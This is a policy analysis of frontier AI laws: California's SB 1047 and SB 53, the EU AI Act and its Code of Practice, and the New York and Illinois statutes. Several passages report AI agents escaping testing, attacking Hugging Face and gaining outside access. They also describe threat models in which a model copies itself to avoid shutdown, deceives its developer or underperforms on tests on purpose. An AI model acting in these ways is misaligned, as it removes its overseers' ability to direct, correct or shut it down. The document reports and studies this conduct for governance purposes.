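The text that went to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. With the 2022 chips described earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That would cost $139 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, so the bill would have applied, but at $1.40 an hour it would cost $97 million, too little for the bill to apply. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operations threshold every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million floor.

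The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
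- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would be guilty of a serious crime
- other harms of comparable gravity.

The bill came closest to addressing loss of control in its clause on models acting with little oversight. It set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties".

A developer's duties came in three stages.

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol described the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer could black out trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public.
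2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything besides training and evaluation, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not go ahead.
3. From then on, it had to send the state a yearly statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

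The bill combined disclosure, audit and liability. Developers would have judged their own models initially, without needing an official's approval in advance. They would have had to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. In deciding whether a developer had met that standard, a court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it and how it compared with those of similar companies.

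Under the bill, the state's attorney general could sue. Fines went up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose compute cost $100 million. They applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to comply before then. The bill protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state, even if their company had broken no law. Cloud providers had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

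### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener changed the bill substantially in mid-August, after resistance had grown over the summer. The state Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, sent Wiener fourteen pages of objections on 2 August. Anthropic (2024) had offered in July to support the bill if he amended it, and assessed the amended version in a letter to Newsom on 21 August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that Wiener said he had addressed the industry's "core concerns" without making every change requested.

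| Objection | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Officers could face criminal charges over uncertain forecasts of risk (Andreessen Horowitz) | Statements to the state under penalty of perjury | Civil penalties only |
| A new regulator would issue rigid guidance (Anthropic) and could widen its own reach (Andreessen Horowitz) | A Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, whose rules needed the approval of a nine-member board |
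| The state could punish developers before any harm (Anthropic) | Broad powers to do so | Fines only after harm or under imminent threat, but court orders still possible earlier |
| Nobody could say what "reasonable assurance" of safety meant (Andreessen Horowitz) | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| The rules would catch start-ups that adapt a large model, whatever they spend (Andreessen Horowitz) | No minimum cost for fine-tuning | More than $10 million |
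| The shutdown duty extended to models outside the developer's control (Andreessen Horowitz) | All covered models | Only models the developer controls |

Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between the original and what it had asked for. It still disliked the 72-hour deadline, the checks on cloud customers and the breadth of the whistleblower clause, but now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Few other opponents changed their position. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. Anthropic thought supporters were partly responsible for the opposition because they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

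### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter sent the same day as Anthropic's. It supported the aim of safe development, but argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would drive talent out of California. Anthropic agreed that federal action might be best in theory, but it thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away and feared that Congress would not act in time.

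According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally deal with the matter, and complained that OpenAI had not criticised what the bill actually did. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a commentary by a supporter, asked whether OpenAI would back the same text as a federal law. The question was fair, because OpenAI's letter proposed no alternative duties for frontier developers. The bill also would not have applied where federal law overrode it, and it required the state's audit rules and safety guidance to be consistent with federal guidance. These provisions address the worry about contradictory standards, but many states could still each write their own.

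NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, predicted that SB 1047 would have "severe unintended consequences" for innovation. More than 130 founders and the start-up incubator Y Combinator signed a letter saying the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", LAist reported. Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Wiener replied that companies' similar predictions about the state's 2018 privacy and net neutrality laws had not come true, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*.

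Andreessen Horowitz offered only weak evidence that the bill would affect start-ups. The firm noted that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model. It also named three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and the companies had trained these models from scratch. The firm had a better argument about future models. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, as its letter reported, developers at 3 × 10^25 operations would pass the bill's main threshold of 10^26 within about ten months. The $100 million threshold would still have exempted most small companies.

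Other critics thought the bill aimed at the wrong dangers. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener in a letter that it was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that there were no standard tests yet for the harms it described. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom with their concerns, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) remained opposed after the amendments, although they liked the whistleblower protection, CalCompute and the new public reporting. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, dismissed the bill as a product of "science fiction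 fantasies".

AI researchers were also divided, with Hinton and Bengio supporting the bill and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Meta's LeCun opposing it. Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, said California should pass it, according to *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, which put some of them at odds with their employers. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers had publicly criticised the company's opposition. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 120 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill, also urged Newsom to sign.

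Supporters and opponents could each cite a poll. The California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and might cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and 28% supported it. YouGov polled US voters for a group that co-sponsored the bill, described safety tests for the most powerful systems, and found 78% in favour. The chamber's question was more misleading, because the amended bill would not have created the agency and few small start-ups would have come near its thresholds, but YouGov's question did not mention any costs.

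### Liability for other people's misuse

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, argued that the bill would make developers liable for situations they could not prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Lofgren likewise said the bill would hold a model's original developer responsible when somebody else misused the model.

The bill covered critical harms that a model had "materially enabled", even if someone else caused them, so a developer might have been liable for an attack by a customer. The bill would have voided contracts that passed this liability on to users. But to hold a developer liable, the attorney general would have had to show both the harm and that the developer had broken one of its duties.

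If an attacker had used a model to help make a pathogen that killed thousands of people, the state would have had a strong case against a developer that had skipped its tests and whose model gave out instructions on request. A developer that had tested thoroughly and matched the best safeguards in the industry would have had a good, though not certain, defence if the attacker had used a trick nobody had foreseen. The bill would not have treated the attack as a critical harm if the model had supplied only information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

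The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that negligence law already imposed a general duty of ordinary care. Andreessen Horowitz replied that software contracts usually block negligence claims for purely economic loss. This suggests the bill would have added liability for financial damage, but it matters less for deaths and injuries. Anthropic, which would have been among the companies liable, welcomed the change. It thought companies would be encouraged to write safety protocols that worked if they shared responsibility for foreseeable misuse and that responsibility depended on the quality of their protocols.

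Sherman was right that a developer could face a risk it had no means of reducing, and in that case the bill forbade the release. Lofgren was also right that standards were missing. Without agreed tests, a developer might learn only in court whether it had taken reasonable care. So the bill did leave developers uncertain about their liability, but it did not make them liable for every misuse.

### Open-weight models

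Meta had more to lose from the bill's liability rules than rivals that kept their models closed. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that people had downloaded its Llama 3 models 20 million times by August 2024. Lofgren predicted that the liability would lead developers to stop releasing their models openly. She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

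The final text met her point about shutdown, since the duty did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. Developers could not escape liability for those copies as easily. A user who spent enough on fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model, with their own duties, but the original developer still had to consider what users who spent less might do. The bill was unclear here because its definition of a "covered model derivative", read literally, included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, although removing safeguards can cost far less. But developers could not have relied on this gap, because their tests had to cover changes made after training, including the removal of safeguards, which the bill listed.

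Under SB 1047, Meta could have kept openly releasing models that were harmless even without their safeguards. Releasing a model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon once a user had removed its safeguards would probably have been illegal. The bill's supporters wanted this distinction, but developers could not know in advance what level of danger a court would allow, and a cautious company might have held back a safe model too.

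Lofgren and Eshoo also questioned whether the restriction would work, since someone in another state could release a similar model for Californians to download. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials needed for weapons. Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal review that recommended monitoring open-weight models for the time being instead of restricting them. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI complained that the bill's definitions were vague and that its compute thresholds would soon be out of date.

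### Models or uses

Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments normally regulate technology when it reaches consumers and leave research and development alone. Newsom (2024) took a similar view in his veto message, objecting that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

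Regulating how AI is used makes sense for many harms. The same language model may draft a birthday message or help decide who gets a loan, and only the loan decision calls for checks on discrimination. A lender is also easy to find and can explain what it did. But people planning the worst misuse, such as a biological attack, won't register as users in a high-risk sector or follow rules on deployment. The developer may be the only party able to stop them in advance.

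Developers can also lose control of a model before there is any use to regulate, as happened in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 covered such cases only in part. Its security and shutdown duties applied from before training, but its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk exempted evaluation.

Newsom's complaint about basic functions also overstated the burden. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill, because the developer would have had to test and protect the model once for all its functions. His objection to the size threshold was more convincing. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that a law covering only the most expensive models would give the public a "false sense of security". The state agency could have lowered the threshold for computing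 operations, but a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would still have been exempt. But this was a reason to extend the bill, and the veto left large models uncovered as well.

### The votes, the veto and what survived

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval by 30 to 9 the next day.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, as well as OpenAI's main argument, that the state had no role in matters of national security. He objected to the bill's size threshold, its neglect of how people deploy AI, and its lack of what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing and to more than a dozen bills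 on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

Wiener answered that the veto left "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers on companies building an extremely powerful technology while Congress remained paralysed, according to *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, a copy of a report by The Verge. Newsom had no ready reply for the largest models, because the federal guidance he cited was voluntary. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. An override needed two-thirds of each house. The Senate vote for the bill had reached that level, but the Assembly vote was six short of the required 54, and the legislature let the veto stand.

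Newsom then convened a group of experts, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Senator Scott Wiener that drew on their recommendations. It kept SB 1047's published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and public computing cluster, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office. It dropped the shutdown capability, the compulsory audits, the checks on cloud customers, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and the new liability for critical harm.

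## The European Union's rules for the most capable models, and the objections of European industry

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Union already had a law covering some of the same dangers. Its AI Act, the world's first AI law to span all sectors, had entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

Most of the Act regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or lend to, or that serve as safety components in products like medical devices. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models and contains the Act's main provisions on catastrophic risk. European companies have complained about both parts, often calling either one just the "AI Act", so a complaint about the Act is not necessarily about its rules for frontier models.

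### Models with "systemic risk"

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks that come specifically from a model's high-impact capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Human extinction would qualify, but so would much smaller harms. Unlike SB 1047's definition, the Act's sets no minimum for casualties or damage.

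Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists risks such as major accidents and disruption of critical sectors (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER V*), as well as control problems related to alignment and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties.

A model falls into the category if it is among the most advanced of its time or has an equivalent impact. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Unlike SB 1047, the Act sets no minimum cost. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission must also change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the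 Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* put the number of affected companies at five to fifteen worldwide.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will do so. Article 55, whose wording appears in RGPD's *Article 55*, then imposes four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
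- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Article 55 requires them to disclose information to the regulator and to meet duties of care. Only the regulator can enforce those duties, because the Act has no counterpart to SB 1047's new liability for critical harm.

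### The Code of Practice and loss of control

Article 55 does not specify which tests are good enough or when a risk is small enough. The Commission therefore had independent experts draft a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models of any size.

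The safety chapter requires developers to always examine four risks, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Unlike SB 1047, the Code treats loss of control as a separate subject, defined as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in goals, and AI systems improving other AI systems.

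The developer first works out how the risk could arise, for instance through a model that copies itself to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. It then tests whether the model has the necessary abilities and whether it tends to use them. The tests must guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. Next, the developer compares the results with limits it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may go ahead only once every systemic risk is acceptable.

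The process resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it has a similar weakness because each developer defines acceptable risk for itself. Two companies could reach opposite decisions about models with identical test results and both claim to be following the Code. The Commission can challenge a careless limit, but there is no agreed figure for an acceptable chance of losing control.

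Signatories to the Code must bring in outside evaluators unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or no qualified evaluator is available, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article. The second exemption is worrying because qualified evaluators may be scarcest for the newest and least understood models. The Code also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's escape with its own trained parameters, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

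### Who signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2025, saying it reflected principles of transparency and safety that the company had long supported. Google also signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals or the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI supported the safety chapter but thought the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Neither Google nor xAI objected mainly to assessing the risk of catastrophe, and xAI accepted that duty while rejecting the rest of the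 Code.

Meta went further and refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty, went well beyond the Act, and would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe. He was objecting to the rules for frontier models themselves, but he did not deny that such models could be dangerous.

Developers that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the law, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must show compliance by other means. They lose the certainty of an accepted method and may have to answer more questions.

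### Objections to rules for models, 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a draft of the Act with duties for developers of "foundation models", then the common name for large general-purpose models. More than 150 executives responded with an open letter at the end of that month. The signatories included executives from Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken, as well as Meta's Yann LeCun. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, helped initiate the letter.

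The letter's signatories objected that the draft would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of how people used them. They predicted that high compliance costs and liability risks would drive companies and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body, because so little was yet known about the real risks of generative AI.

The letter appeared a month after the *Statement on AI Risk*, but the executives argued about competitiveness and did not try to rebut the argument that AI could cause human extinction. They objected to the Parliament's draft, which was much broader than the later systemic-risk rules. It had no compute threshold, so its duties could have reached a modest European model that nobody considered a danger to humanity. An executive could reasonably oppose that draft and still favour strict tests for a handful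 of the largest models. But the letter did not propose such tests, and broad principles alone would not have obliged a frontier developer to run them.

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, wrote in November 2023 that the AI Act had begun as a product safety law and should remain one, with obligations falling on applications. That month, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of detailed statutory duties. In December, negotiators agreed on light duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

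Mistral opposed binding rules at the level of the model, where the Act now addresses loss of control. Like Newsom's case for regulating uses, its approach suits a diagnostic tool that a hospital buys, but not a model that escapes before it is sold. Mistral also had a commercial interest, since it was building general-purpose models and trying to catch up with richer American companies.

Christian Klein, the head of the German software company SAP, also preferred to regulate results. He told CNBC in 2024 that Europe should not regulate the technology itself, because European start-ups would then struggle to compete with American and Chinese rivals. Klein's examples came from business software, which SAP sells, but taken literally, his principle would rule out Article 55, which applies before a model has produced any result.

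### The 2025 letter, Siemens and SAP

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They complained that unclear and overlapping rules made it harder for European firms to build AI and to use it in their industries.

Their request covered both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. For Airbus or Mercedes-Benz, the high-risk rules were the more direct concern. A carmaker that builds AI into a vehicle has to reconcile AI rules with vehicle safety rules. Article 55 does not apply to it unless it becomes the provider of a frontier model. Adapting another company's model rarely makes it one, because the Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than about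 a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a modification that large would take the 10,000 chips described earlier nearly ten days.

Still, the signatories had also asked for a delay to the rules for models. If the Commission had agreed, it would have postponed Article 55 until August 2027, whatever each company's main concern was. A carmaker might have specifically wanted Article 55 delayed, because strict rules can lead American developers to release their models late in Europe or not at all. Mistral had a more direct interest as a model developer, but it soon signed the whole Code despite having asked for a delay. ASML's interests became more mixed in September 2025, when it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder.

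Siemens and SAP did not sign the letter, although Siemens Energy, a separate company, did. The chief executives of Siemens and SAP criticised EU rules in a joint interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that July. Roland Busch of Siemens said that asking for a pause did not go far enough. He complained of overlapping and contradictory rules and called the EU's Data Act, which governs access to data from connected devices, "toxic" for digital business models. Both complaints fitted the business of Siemens, which builds factory equipment and holds large amounts of industrial data, but they did not concern tests for loss of control. Klein of SAP wanted Europe to fix its data rules before spending heavily on data centres.

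| Statement | Complaint about rules for models | Complaint about rules for products, uses or data |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, June 2023 (Siemens, Airbus and others) | Yes, the main complaint | Minor |
| Mistral, November 2023 | Yes | No, it accepted product safety rules |
| SAP, 2024 | By implication | No, it preferred rules on results |
| Open letter, July 2025 (Airbus, ASML, Mistral and others) | Yes, it asked for a delay | Yes, it asked for a delay |
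| Siemens and SAP, July 2025 | Not specifically | Yes, the main complaint |

Most of these companies' public objections were therefore to something other than action on existential risk. The two open letters are harder to classify, because their signatories cited cost and confusion but asked for changes that would also have weakened or delayed the Act's protection against catastrophe.

### What the Omnibus delayed

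The Commission initially refused to postpone the rules, but in November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the final text, dated 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems would have begun.

| Rules | Earlier date | Date after the Omnibus |
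|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systemic-risk duties for new models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules for models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Industry won a 16-month delay for uses and a 12-month delay for products, but no delay for frontier models. The Omnibus also eased paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

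The Omnibus gave makers of machinery more time, and it also moved the EU's machinery regulation from one list in the Act to another, because applying both laws together might lead to overlaps, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. For example, the maker of a factory press that uses AI to stop when a worker's hand comes too close would have had to satisfy both the machinery regulation and the Act's high-risk requirements. Now it will mainly follow the machinery regulation, to which the Commission is to add technical requirements for AI. Until then, the existing health and safety requirements still apply, according to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body.

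This change addressed complaints like Siemens's about overlapping rules. It had almost no bearing on existential risk, because a faulty press can maim a worker but cannot spread to other factories or resist being shut down. A politician could consistently support both the relief for machine makers and strict rules for frontier developers.

Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than double the maximum percentage for neglecting systemic risk.

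### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on frontier developers were law for a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Unlike California's attorney general under SB 1047, the Commission does not have to wait for harm or an imminent threat before seeking a fine.

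The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts, including Bengio, advises the Office. The European Commission said the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents of loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

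In late August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dated them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gave 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Most of the companies it contacted therefore faced questions about copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

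The safety questions became more urgent when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

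Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The agents were being tested when they broke out. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

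Under that reading, the duties begin only when a model escapes, so the Commission can act afterward, but the developer has no clear obligation under the Act to contain an unreleased model beforehand. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, which supports a broader reading, but a court may have to decide how far those words limit the exemption. Loss of control is the risk most affected, because the most capable model at any time is often one that its developer has not yet released.

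Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, is not firmly convinced by the warnings of extinction. In an October interview carried by Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she said that companies raising the possibility could be doing so as part of their marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She considered cybersecurity the main risk for now and biological weapons a more serious one for the future. Her position suggests that officials can enforce these rules without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

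On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed the required reports, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Several news outlets had already described the requests as an investigation, but Virkkunen described an investigation as a possible next step. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine or formal proceedings against either company.

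## State disclosure and audit laws, and the attempts to override them

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, and its members had spent much of the previous eighteen months arguing about whether federal law should override state laws.

### What the three laws require

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a milder version of the vetoed bill. The law took effect in January 2026.

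The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also:

- publish a framework explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, secure unreleased models and respond to incidents, and then follow it
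- summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model
- report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from using models inside the company
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 explicitly includes loss of control. Extinction would qualify, but a gradual loss of human influence would not, because it would involve no single incident.

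The legislature listed the topics a framework must cover but left the safety standards to the developer. Because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, a company that makes demanding promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. The law is also weak on detecting violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stricter rules, objected that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have covered other staff and contractors too.

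The reporting duty has a gap that matters for existential risk, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 killed or injured no one. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another heading, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

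New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act soon after Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An amendment then brought the act closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 sets. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Officials may therefore be able to add detail without a new statute.

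Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the act's definitions and thresholds closely tracked those in the other two laws. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, and private citizens have no right to sue under it.

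| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Similar | Similar, plus an annual independent audit |
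| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Definition of catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Closely follows California's | Closely follows California's |

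The fullest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of that, and a much smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. Public embarrassment may deter those developers more than the fine.

These laws place almost no burden on companies that only use AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a business is not a frontier developer under New York's act if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on other companies' models. A hospital that buys an AI system to summarise patient notes would have no duties under the act.

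### Outside audits

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley (2026), another law firm, saw this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work as intended.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks a developer's compliance. However, much of what the developer must comply with is a framework it wrote itself. An audit can expose a company that promised to test for biological weapons capabilities and then skipped the test. It is less useful against a company that ran the promised test and found a serious danger, but had set its limit for action too high.

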